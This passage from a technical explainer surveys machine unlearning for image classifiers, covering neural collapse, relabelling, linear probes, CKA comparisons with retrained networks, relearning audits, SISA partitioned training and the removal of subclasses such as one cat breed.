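Gao and colleagues explain their results using neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers trained until they make almost no errors on their training pictures. The features of each class cluster tightly around the class's mean. The class means, measured from the overall average, end up equally far apart and as far apart as possible, an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Each class's row in the head points in the same direction as its mean, so the head in effect assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean.

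After unlearning, the classifier's weight rows for the retain classes still lined up with those classes' mean features, but the row for the forget class did not. Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment. Images from the forget class still clustered together. After random relabelling, a classifier that chose the nearest class mean got 80.25% of them right.

Their Proposition 1 describes the head that results if the class means stay fixed. Let μ_k be the mean of the forget class and μ_i the mean of any retain class. The new rows are then:

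w_k = −(1 − γ)·μ_k

w_i ∝ α·μ_i + β·μ_k

Here α, β and γ are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget class's row turns to point directly away from that class's pictures, and the other rows turn slightly towards them.

Suppose the means for cat, dog and wolf are arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. Multiplying a mean by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by another mean gives −0.5. The original rows equal the means, so a typical wolf picture scores 1 for wolf and −0.5 for each of the others. Now let α be 0.9, β be 0.2 and γ be 0.1, and take the proportionality constant as 1. The same picture scores:

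- wolf: −0.9 × 1 = −0.9
- cat: 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.25
- dog: 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.25

Wolf now has the lowest score for the picture instead of the highest, although the picture's features have not changed. A typical dog picture scores 0.8 for dog, 0.45 for wolf and −0.55 for cat, so the classifier still labels it dog. Restoring the old wolf row would return the first picture's wolf score to 1.

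Gao and colleagues prove the proposition for NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget class, and state that a similar argument holds for random labels. The proposition assumes that the class means do not move, so it shows only that changing the head is enough to hide a class. The probes provide the evidence that real networks keep the class recognisable.

A model can also reach the same output in other ways. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) found that several unlearning methods push the forget class's bias term in the classification head below zero, which lowers that class's score by the same amount for every image.

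Relabelling can also move a class's features while leaving the class easy to separate from the others. Habbati and colleagues found that relabelling barely changed the early layers of their network but substantially altered the last block. In another experiment they froze that block and the head, so that only earlier layers could learn. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4%, but a probe on CIFAR-10 recognised 96.8% of the class. Because the head was fixed, the misalignment came from the features moving away from it. Gao and colleagues propose tying each row of the head to its class mean to keep the two aligned.

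### What the new labels leave open

Relabelling reliably stops a network from predicting a class, including on new pictures from the same source. It works without a separate filter, lets the owner choose the replacement answer, and can be much faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times faster than retraining and Boundary Expanding was 29.7 times faster.

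The owner specifies labels only for the pictures in the training set, and how far those labels spread to other pictures depends on the rest of the training. In 2021, *Class Clown*, by Felps, Schwickerath and colleagues, used relabelling to hide the fact that a single picture had been in the training data, while keeping the classifier able to recognise that picture's class. They gave the picture one fixed wrong label and trained on it together with about ten correctly labelled pictures of the same class. The classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed. Relabelling the whole class instead spreads the new label to nearly all of its pictures.

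The effect can also spread too far. Ha and colleagues looked at the retain pictures whose features were closest to the forget class, and found that many unlearning methods harmed performance on these pictures more than the overall accuracy suggested. In the wolf classifier, the most wolf-like dogs would probably be affected.

The model's labels are harder to predict for inputs that differ from the relabelled pictures. After the single toy update, the wolf photograph scores 4.04 for dog and 3.01 for wolf. A wolf in deeper snow, with a snow feature of 2 instead of 1, scores 4.18 for dog and 4.87 for wolf, so the model still labels it "wolf". More training on similar photographs would probably fix this case. But accuracy on held-out CIFAR pictures is weak evidence of how the model will label drawings, night-time footage or a wolf half hidden behind a tree.

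More than one rule can also fit the new labels. In the toy update, dog's weight for snow rose from 0 to 0.15, so snow now counts as evidence for "dog". If every relabelled wolf stands in snow, "snow means dog" fits those photographs as well as "wolves are dogs" does, and the network may mislabel a cat in snow. The owner can add correctly labelled photographs of cats in snow, but has to think of the problem first.

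## When a class counts as removed

After random relabelling, the network that Gao and colleagues tested never named the forgotten class, but a probe could still find the class in its features. Whether this counts as removal depends on what the owner wanted. Researchers use at least four criteria, which suit different aims:

| Criterion | How to check it | Aim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The model never outputs the class | Count its predictions of the class | Preventing an error |
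| The model behaves like one never shown the class | Compare its outputs with the retrained reference's | Deleting the influence of data |
| Its representation matches such a model's | Compare its features with the retrained reference's | Deleting the influence of data, including inside the network |
| No simple classifier can pick the class out | Train a linear probe, or try to teach the class again | Removing a capability |

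Google's block on "gorilla" is meant to prevent an error, so it works if the word never appears. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs wants the photographs to stop affecting the model, so the natural comparison is a model that was never trained on them. An owner who worries that someone will restore the class from a copy of the weights needs a network that cannot easily relearn the class.

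A network can meet one criterion while failing another. For example, scrambling all its features would hide wolves from every probe, but the network would also stop recognising cats and dogs, so it would not behave like one retrained without wolves.

### Deleting examples and deleting a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field has used "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining reverses the effect of training on particular examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept that the examples represent, even if the owner provides only some examples of it.

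The usual formal definition of machine unlearning describes untraining. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A(D∖S) the weights that retraining produces without S, and U the weights that the unlearning method produces. For every set R of possible weights, the definition requires:

Pr[A(D∖S) in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in R] + δ

Pr[U in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) in R] + δ

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The numbers ε and δ set how far the probabilities under unlearning may differ from those under retraining. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and retraining produces weights in some set 20% of the time, the unlearning method must produce weights in that set between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

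By this standard, a model can forget pictures and still classify them correctly. If the owner deletes 50 of 5,000 wolf photographs, a network retrained on the rest will still recognise most of the 50, and a network that has correctly unlearned them should too. It loses only what it learned from those 50 and not from the others.

Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without any example of the concept, including examples outside the forget set. If the forget set contains every example, this is the same as retraining without the forget set. This is usually true in class removal, because the labels identify every example of the class.

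Under this definition, a network that never trained on wolves counts as a perfect result, even if its features happen to separate wolves from dogs well. An owner who wants to remove the ability to tell them apart needs a stricter definition.

### What a successful probe proves

Critics of unlearning methods often argue from probes. Written out, the argument is:

- A linear probe on the treated network's features recognises the forget class in new pictures.
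- The probe can do this only if the features separate that class from the others.
- The features separate the class only because the network trained on it.
- A class counts as removed only if nothing the network learned from its examples remains.
- Therefore, the class does not count as removed.

The probe's accuracy shows that the features separate the class, but the claim about the cause is false. Gao and colleagues also retrained networks from scratch without one class, and probes on these networks recognised 77.35% of the missing class's images on CIFAR-10 and 85.20% on CIFAR-100.

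Gao and colleagues explain this by feature transferability, meaning that features learned for some classes also help distinguish others. A network trained only on cats and dogs would probably learn a muzzle feature. If wolves tend to have longer muzzles than dogs, a probe can use that feature to separate them. The probe learns which values mean "wolf" from its own labelled examples.

One way to repair the argument is to subtract the retrained network's probe accuracy and count only the excess as evidence that the class has left something behind. The results of Gao and colleagues then look like this, with every row after the first showing percentage points above or below the retrained network:

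| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network's probe accuracy | 77.35% | 85.20% | 60.94% | 30.36% |
| Original network | +16.67 | −10.20 | +14.96 | +35.72 |
| Random labels | +15.14 | −6.20 | +11.14 | +27.46 |
| SCRUB | −2.56 | −12.80 | +5.98 | +26.54 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.26 | −18.00 | +1.38 | +24.32 |

On CIFAR-10, random relabelling leaves almost as much excess as doing nothing, so the criticism of it is justified. SCRUB and NegGrad+ leave no excess on CIFAR-10 but a large excess on Tiny-ImageNet.

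The column for one CIFAR-100 class shows a weakness of the comparison. The original network scores ten points below the retrained one, even though it trained on the class, so every method passes, including leaving the network unchanged. Some of this gap may be noise, because a CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test pictures. The comparison is more informative when related classes are removed together. The ten forgotten CIFAR-100 classes made up two whole superclasses, so the retrained network had fewer similar classes to learn from.

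Gao and colleagues instead argue that unlearning methods should aim for lower probe accuracy than retraining gives. They note that NegGrad+ already achieves this for one CIFAR-10 class, with a slight loss of accuracy on the retained classes.

That goal makes sense for removing a capability. If someone can restore the wolf class from a few photographs, the owner doesn't care whether the useful features came from wolves or dogs. For a deletion request, zero excess is enough, and going lower may damage features the remaining classes need.

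### Comparing whole representations

A probe tests only whether a boundary can separate the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares the whole arrangement of the features with the arrangement in retrained networks. It first proves that a network can match a retrained network's outputs on every picture in the dataset and still have a different representation.

The proof relies on directions in feature space that the head ignores. Suppose z is a list of numbers, not all zero, for which W·z = 0. Take a retrained network and add z to the features of every forget-class picture, leaving all other pictures alone. The logits stay the same:

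W·(φ(x) + z) = W·φ(x) + W·z = W·φ(x)

The toy classifier has such a direction once the wolf row is gone, because the cat and dog rows both give snow zero weight. Adding 10 to the snow feature of every wolf would change no prediction, yet a probe could identify the wolves from that feature alone. Real networks have many more of these directions. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its head, which has ten rows on CIFAR-10, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the logits.

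The theorem shows only that such networks can exist. To test whether unlearning methods produce them, *Erased, but Not Gone* trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without the airplane class, each with a different random seed, and measured how similar the treated networks were to these ten.

Comparing features one by one would not work, since the seventh neuron in one network need not correspond to the seventh in another. The study instead uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between pictures:

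CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' features, with one row per picture. XXᵀ is a table of how similar each pair of pictures is in the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA measures how well the tables agree, and it is 1 when they differ by at most a scale factor. If two networks have the same features in a different order, the tables are identical and CKA is 1.

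The study also trained probes and ran a relearning test. In that test, it trained each network further on just five airplane pictures and counted the passes until the network recognised at least 90% of airplanes in the test set. The results for airplanes were:

| Network | Similarity to retrained networks | Probe accuracy | Runs that relearned the class | Passes needed | Retained accuracy afterwards |
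|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.20% | – | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.14% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.02% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.24% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.68% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget class. The retrained network's similarity of 0.800 comes from an additional network that is not one of the ten. It is below 1 because even two correctly retrained networks differ.

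To allow for this variation, the study resampled the ten networks 10,000 times and found that retrained pairs usually scored between 0.777 and 0.836. All the unlearning methods it tested scored outside this range, which shows a mismatch with retraining. A score inside the range would not have proved that the class was gone.

The measures give conflicting results for SCRUB. Its probe accuracy is within a point of the retrained network's, but its similarity score is lower than the original network's, so by that measure SCRUB moved the network away from the reference. SCRUB also shifted the average features of the retained classes in a different direction from retraining, a difference that a probe for airplanes would not detect. The cosine between the two shifts was −0.28, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The SCRUB network relearned airplanes within five passes, but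 by then it got every other class wrong, so it had probably just learned to call everything an airplane.

The result for SSD is better evidence that something of the class survived. All three SSD networks relearned airplanes sooner than any retrained network, and they kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes. Amnesiac, the relabelling method, gave the opposite result. A probe could find airplanes in its network's features, but the network could not relearn the class from five pictures. A probe learns from thousands of labelled airplanes, so it can use a distinction that five pictures are too few to reveal.

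The retrained reference also varies between experiments. Its probe accuracy is 45.14% in *Erased, but Not Gone* but 77.35% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same kind of network and the same dataset. *Erased, but Not Gone* started its networks from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, trained its probes for only ten passes, and removed only airplanes, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes. It is unclear which difference matters most. An excess over the reference is therefore meaningful only when the same team trained and probed both networks in the same way.

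### Teaching the class back without examples

Probes and relearning tests both use labelled pictures, which can teach the class again. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) avoids this problem with an audit that needs only the treated network and the name of the forgotten class.

The auditor generates random lists of numbers, each as long as a feature list, and has the head label them. The lists that the head labels most confidently serve as examples of the retained classes. The auditor relabels those it labels least confidently as the forget class, then trains the head on both groups without changing the feature extractor. The auditor uses real pictures only at the end, to measure whether the network now recognises the forget class.

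Training a network without a wolf label to answer "wolf" whenever its confidence is low catches many wolves, probably because such a network tends to have low confidence on pictures of them. Dehghani and colleagues found that forget-class pictures received lower confidence than correctly classified pictures from the retained classes.

The same trick should then work on a network that has never seen the class, and to some extent it does. The audit raised retrained networks' accuracy on the missing class from 0 to 32.72% on average on CIFAR-10, and from 0 to 46.70% on CIFAR-100. Dehghani and colleagues therefore report two scores. The Relearning Score (RS) combines the gain on the forget class with the preservation of the others:

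F = gain in forget-class accuracy, or 0 if there is none

K = 1 − loss in retained accuracy, or 1 if there is none

RS = 2 × F × K / (F + K)

The first score, RS, is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both of its parts are high. The second score, ΔRS, is RS minus the RS of a network retrained without the same class.

For example, on CIFAR-10, the audit raised the average forget-class accuracy of DELETE, a recent unlearning method, from 0 to 95.19%, while retained accuracy fell from 94.97% to 90.82%. F is therefore about 0.95 and K about 0.96, which gives an RS of 0.96. The retrained networks have an RS of 0.49, so DELETE's excess is 0.47.

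The published ΔRS scores, which are for the worst of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, are 0.58 for random labels, 0.12 for SCRUB and 0.11 for NegGrad+. The highest of ten results will usually be above zero even when there is no real effect, so the two small values may be due to chance. This reading agrees with the probe results of Gao and colleagues, who found a large CIFAR-10 excess for random labels and none for the other two methods.

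The two kinds of test give opposite results on CIFAR-100, so how much of a class remains depends on how someone tries to recover it. After the audit, networks treated with SCRUB recognised 75% of the forgotten class on average, compared with 46.70% for retrained networks. Gao and colleagues' probes, however, had recognised less of the class in SCRUB's networks than in retrained ones.

Dehghani and colleagues warn that a high RS with a ΔRS near zero is not evidence of structure left over from the class, because even retrained networks reached an RS of 0.86 on CIFAR-100. But a high RS is still a problem for an owner who wants to remove a capability, because someone with the weights can restore much of the class without any images.

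Language models raise the same concern. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### Why the weights cannot show which data went in

All these comparisons examine the finished network. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that this cannot prove that an owner has deleted the influence of data, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights.

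The argument starts from the fact that each step of gradient descent uses only the average slope over a batch of pictures. For example, if a classifier has a single weight and a batch contains a wolf photograph with a slope of 0.6 and a cat photograph with a slope of 0.2, the average is 0.4. Two dog photographs with slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 have the same average, so they would produce the same step.

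An owner who has kept a training log can therefore replace the wolf and cat in it with the two dogs. The edited log describes a run that never used the wolf photograph but ended at the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A real network has millions of slopes to match, so the match is only approximate. But anyone who reruns a log already has to tolerate small errors, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. In their experiments, Thudi and colleagues found usable replacements for standard models and datasets.

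If unlearning only meant having weights that training without a given photograph could produce, the model's owner could achieve it by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with borrowed bricks. Suppose two friends lent the builder identical bricks and only one was used. If the friend whose brick is in the castle wants it back, the builder could hand over the other friend's brick and leave the castle alone.

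They conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure the owner followed. That procedure must remove the data's effect, and an outsider must be able to check that the owner carried it out. A training log is not enough for that check, because the owner can forge it.

The argument is more convincing for single photographs than for a whole class. For any picture not labelled "wolf", the gradient of the loss with respect to the wolf logit is the predicted probability of wolf, which is never negative. With plain gradient descent, a batch of only cats and dogs therefore never raises the bias in the wolf row, whereas wolf photographs often do. A training log without wolves could not contain steps that raise it. This check only prevents an owner from passing off the original wolf classifier as one trained without wolves. It is unavailable once the wolf row is gone, and similarity to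 a retrained network still does not prove which pictures the owner used.

### Exact removal by partitioned training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a procedure that meets the stricter standard in 2019, in another paper called *Machine Unlearning*. They arrange the training in advance so that each example affects only a small part of the system. The method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

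1. Split the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the model's weights before adding each new slice.
4. To classify a picture, let all the models vote and choose the most common label.

To delete a photograph, the owner finds the model trained on it, restores the weights saved before training on the slice that contains it, and retrains from there without the photograph. The other models were not trained on the photograph, so they don't change. If the owner follows the procedure correctly, the resulting models have exactly the same probability distribution as models trained without the photograph from the start, so ε and δ are both zero.

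With S shards and R slices per shard, the best-case speed-up over full retraining for one request is (R + 1) × S / 2. For 20 shards of 50 slices, that would be 510 times. The speed-up shrinks quickly as requests accumulate and affect more shards. With this arrangement, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers.

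Each model also learns from less data, which lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two percentage points.

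Ordinary SISA does little to help remove a whole class. If the owner distributes the pictures at random, every shard contains wolves, probably from its first slice onwards, so the owner has to retrain every model from scratch.

In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) assign each class to exactly one shard, so removing a class requires retraining only one model. With CIFAR-10 and two shards, each model learns five classes.

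Slicing by class makes a model forget earlier classes as it trains on new ones. Mahi and colleagues counter this by mixing a sample of the earlier slices into each new one. With two shards of five slices, replaying 20% of the earlier data gave an accuracy of 69.7% before unlearning and 67.8% after. Replaying 30% gave 73.1% and 70.7%, and replaying 40% gave 73.9% and 71.1%. They chose 30% because replaying 40% added little accuracy for the extra training time.

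Dividing the classes also means that no model learns to tell apart classes in different shards. If wolves are in one shard and dogs in the other, the system has to compare the confidence of two models, each trained on only half the labels. The final version of the design adds a gating network, which learns to send each picture to the right model. If the gating network trained on wolves, the owner has to retrain it too for the removal to be exact. Bourtoule and colleagues had considered a similar learned controller but decided that its modest gain in accuracy did not justify the extra retraining.

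Exact removal can satisfy a deletion request if someone can verify the procedure, but it does not guarantee that the system cannot recognise wolves. The remaining models still have the features they learned from other animals, and, as with any retrained network, those features may be enough for a probe to identify wolves.

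## Taking out a subcategory that shares its label

Suppose the owner of the cat, dog and wolf classifier wants to exclude Persian cats but keep all other cats. The head has no separate row for Persians, so the owner cannot block them without blocking every other cat.

Changing the weights is also harder than for a whole class, because Persians and tabbies depend on the same row. If the owner relabels a Persian as "dog" and trains the head for one step, the cat score of any picture x changes by:

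change = −η × g × (φ(Persian)·φ(x) + 1)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss for the cat logit, and φ(Persian)·φ(x) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two feature lists. The 1 comes from the row's constant. If the Persian has features of 3 for fur and 1 for a flat face, and a tabby has 2 and 0, the bracket is 11 for the Persian and 7 for the tabby. A step that lowers the Persian's cat score by 1.1 therefore also lowers the tabby's by 0.7. Removing wolves similarly lowers dogs' wolf score, but this does dogs no harm.

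Training on correctly labelled tabbies at the same time can repair the damage, for instance by giving the flat-face feature a large negative weight in the cat row. But the classifier then has to tell Persians from other cats, which it didn't have to do with its original labels.

SSD, the method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, seems harder to tune when the forget set shares its label with other images. One setting controls how much more important a weight must be to the forget set than to the training data as a whole before SSD shrinks it. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tested values of this setting on rocket pictures in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*. Values from 10 to 80 worked when "rocket" was its own label, but only values from 5 to 25 worked when the same pictures were part of a broader vehicle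 label.

Someone also has to identify the Persian cats, because the training data labels them only as "cat". Researchers usually avoid this work by using a dataset that already has finer labels and hiding those labels from the network. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100, for example, are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, and a version called CIFAR-20 keeps only the superclass labels. The network trains on those, and the researchers use the finer labels to pick out the forget set. Someone whose pictures are labelled only "cat" would have to sort them first. Any Persian missed in the sorting stays among the retained cats, and further training teaches the network to classify it as a cat.

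### What the classifier should answer

A Persian cat is a cat, so the label the owner wants to change is correct. The classifier could give Persian cats another label, refuse to answer, or treat them like any unfamiliar cat.

Giving the subcategory's examples another label would make their labels false, and it can also reveal the removal. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, repeat an example of a model that recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom. Nobody would expect that mistake from a model that had never been trained on Boeings, so an attacker can infer that someone has tampered with the model. They call this the Streisand effect.

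A classifier that refuses to label Persians avoids giving a false answer, but it still has to detect them, just as it has to detect wolves to label them "other". Refusal could suit an owner who only needs the classifier not to give an answer, but not one who wants to remove its ability to recognise Persians.

A deletion request calls for the network to match the reference model retrained without the Persian examples, and so to treat a Persian as an unfamiliar cat. The network may well still answer "cat", which counts as success by this standard.

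### Dropping a subclass and retraining

A network retrained without a whole class always scores zero on it. A network retrained without a subclass can still give that subclass's examples the correct superclass label, so its accuracy on them has to be measured experimentally.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20, then trained it again from scratch without one subclass. They measured how often each network gave pictures of that subclass the correct superclass label. For lamps, in the superclass of household electrical devices, the share fell from 74.22% to 11.31%. For the sea, in the superclass of large natural outdoor scenes, it fell only from 97.66% to 80.93%.

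Schoepf and colleagues ran the same test on five subclasses, with a ResNet-18 and with a Vision Transformer, a larger network of a different design:

| Subclass left out | Its siblings | ResNet-18, before | ResNet-18, retrained | Transformer, before | Transformer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Cloud, forest, mountain, plain | 96.27% | 91.47% | 99.22% | 95.12% |
| Baby | Boy, girl, man, woman | 86.98% | 80.03% | 96.44% | 93.23% |
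| Lamp | Clock, keyboard, telephone, television | 72.66% | 22.95% | 89.58% | 34.55% |
| Rocket | Lawn mower, streetcar, tank, tractor | 79.34% | 10.74% | 94.53% | 22.26% |
| Mushroom | Apple, orange, pear, sweet pepper | 72.22% | 10.48% | 97.05% | 26.57% |

Similarity to the siblings probably explains this. A baby looks much like other people, and a picture of the sea has the same horizon and open sky as a picture of a plain. But a lamp doesn't look much like a keyboard, or a rocket like a lawn mower. Foster and colleagues give this reason for the few rockets that the retrained network still gets right, but neither team measured the similarity. The other 19 labels probably matter too, because a lamp keeps its label only if it looks more like a clock or a television than like anything in another superclass, such as furniture.

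The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. The two teams' results for lamps differ by more than ten points on the same kind of network, though both find that lamps do much worse than seas. The transformer's results may also be too high. Such networks often start from weights trained on ImageNet, as Cheng and colleagues' did, and ImageNet includes images of mushrooms and table lamps. A network that starts this way has already been trained on lamps, even if it is later "retrained without lamps".

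A classifier retrained without Persians would probably still label most of them as cats, just as one retrained without babies still labels most babies as people. A model owner who wants the classifier to stop labelling Persians as cats therefore needs a target other than the retrained model.

### Imitating the retrained network

If the goal is to match a model retrained without the removed examples, an unlearning method can forget too much. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a ResNet-18 retrained without any sea pictures still recognised 91.47% of them as outdoor scenes, but after random relabelling the original network recognised only 46.78%.

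Other methods came closer to matching a retrained network, including MU-Mis, which Cheng and colleagues proposed. MU-Mis trains only on the pictures to be forgotten. It makes the score for their label respond less to small changes in the picture, and the score for a randomly chosen other label respond more. After MU-Mis, accuracy was 81.00% on pictures of the sea and 2.91% on pictures of rockets, compared with 80.93% and 2.69% for Cheng and colleagues' retrained network.

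Although the networks have similar accuracy, they give different results under a membership inference attack, which both teams also used. The attack is a program that guesses from a network's outputs whether a picture was in its training data. It classified 51.61% of the sea pictures as training data for the retrained network, which had not been trained on any of them, and 1.25% after MU-Mis.

The teams disagree about whether that is good. Cheng and colleagues prefer a low figure because less information then leaks about what was in the training data. Foster and colleagues want the figure to match the retrained network's, since an unusually low one is another form of the Streisand effect. Foster and colleagues' standard seems better here, because Cheng and colleagues also say that a treated model should approach the retrained model. However, a different attack did little better than guessing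 after MU-Mis. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 47.4% on the retrained network.

Removal requests can also arrive one after another. Cheng and colleagues removed orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips in turn. These are all the flowers in CIFAR-20, so the last request completed the removal of the whole class. By then, accuracy on the retained pictures had fallen to 76.33% for the network treated with SSD, compared with 84.59% for the MU-Mis network and 84.83% for the retrained network. SSD shrinks weights without later training to repair the damage, so the losses can add up.

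### Whether coarse labels erase the subclass

Neural collapse, the tight clustering of each label's features late in training, seems to predict that a network trained only on the label "cat" will keep no information that distinguishes Persians from tabbies. If so, the network contains nothing specific to Persians to edit.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested the prediction by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its features had collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. This division appeared early in training, before the five-way grouping, and remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

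To measure how much of the original classes had survived, they tried to recover them without using the original training labels:

1. They reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar pictures close together.
2. They had a clustering algorithm split each merged class into two groups.
3. They trained a linear probe on the features, with the ten groups as its labels.
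4. They tested the probe on the original ten classes, using whichever matching of groups to class names gave the highest score.

The probe was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Merging the labels had barely changed the features, even though the output no longer distinguished the merged classes.

This result may not let an owner find the Persians by clustering the cats instead of sorting the pictures by hand, because two breeds of cat are much harder to separate than airplanes and dogs. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, the subclasses separated only partly. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stood apart from bicycles and motorcycles, which were mixed together, as were crabs and lobsters. Random groups of five classes separated much better. The effect also depended on the type of network, appearing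 in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

A theoretical result seems to point the other way. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analysed a simple two-layer network trained on pictures made of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole superclass, some contain a feature of one subclass, and the rest are noise. They proved that training on coarse labels teaches the network the common features well but not the subclass features, while training on fine labels teaches it both.

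This happens because training strengthens frequent features faster. If a fifth of the cats are Persian, the common feature appears in every cat picture and the Persian feature in only one in five. Once the common feature is enough to label the pictures correctly, there is little error left to strengthen the Persian feature. The network trained on coarse labels therefore still makes many errors on hard pictures where the common feature is missing, such as a close-up of a cat's fur, while the one trained on fine labels makes few.

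Both results can hold because a feature can be weak but still easy to detect. Suppose Persians score 0.1 higher than other cats on a feature that otherwise varies by only 0.01. A clustering algorithm could separate the two groups almost perfectly. But if the features common to all cats usually add 3 points to the cat score, an extra 0.1 will not make up for their absence.

The two teams also studied different kinds of subclass. Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network must learn to recognise each of them to learn their merged label. Hong and colleagues analysed subclasses that share a feature, which is enough to identify the label on most pictures. Persians and tabbies are more like those subclasses, and like the bicycles and motorcycles. A classifier trained on "cat" may therefore have only a faint Persian feature, or none separate from its features for other cats.

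### What an overall score hides

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe classifiers that do well on a diagnosis as a whole but badly on some unlabelled subclasses of it. They found relative differences in performance of around 20% on medically important subsets. In one example, many X-rays labelled as collapsed lung show a patient who already has a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the tube but miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet.

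Checking a subclass removal requires subclass labels for the examples that stay as well as those removed, because overall accuracy can hide damage to the sibling subclasses. In CIFAR-20, a removed subclass has four siblings among the 99 subclasses that remain. If accuracy on those siblings fell by 40 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points. An owner who removed Persians from a cat class and looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss serious damage to the tabbies.

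### Changing the picture instead of the network

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, September 2026) proposes altering the input instead of the weights. ERASE adds a faint pattern to every picture that the network classifies as a cat, designed to remove the label from Persians but not from other cats.

In a one-time preparation step, the program computes how the loss for the correct superclass would change with each pixel of each training picture, and keeps only the sign of each change. It averages these signs within each subclass to produce a pattern for that subclass. Adding the pattern to the subclass's pictures tends to make the network less sure of their label.

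When a request arrives, the program combines two patterns, each scaled to length 1:

p = ε_f × (pattern for Persians) − ε_r × (average pattern for the other cats)

Adding the Persian pattern makes Persians harder to recognise as cats, and subtracting the other pattern makes the remaining cats easier to recognise. Using the training pictures of cats, the program then adjusts only the two numbers ε_f and ε_r to raise the loss on Persians and lower it on the other cats.

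The network first classifies each picture as usual, and the program keeps any answer other than "cat". If the answer is "cat", the program adds the pattern p, scaled to the overall size of the picture's pixel values, and the network classifies the altered picture. Unlike the refusal system described earlier, this method never explicitly decides whether the cat is a Persian, but building p still requires a list of Persians.

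Chakrabarti and Baranwal tested ERASE against several methods that change the weights. With a ResNet-18 and the 20 superclass labels, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Forgotten subclass | Its siblings | All retained subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.83% | 82.83% | 82.83% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 9.85% | 26.61% | 60.69% |
| DELETE | 18.41% | 40.57% | 77.69% |
| Gradient ascent and descent | 25.76% | 78.61% | 81.24% |
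| ERASE | 28.53% | 76.01% | 81.73% |

Boundary Unlearning and DELETE forgot the most, but each reduced accuracy on the sibling subclasses by about half or more. ERASE did far less damage. So did gradient ascent and descent, which works like NegGrad+ and here slightly outperformed ERASE on both the forgotten subclass and its siblings. The advantage of ERASE is clearer on unrelated classes, because it has no effect on pictures that the network assigns to another superclass. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on the retained subclasses was 82.76%, compared with 67.45% for gradient ascent and descent.

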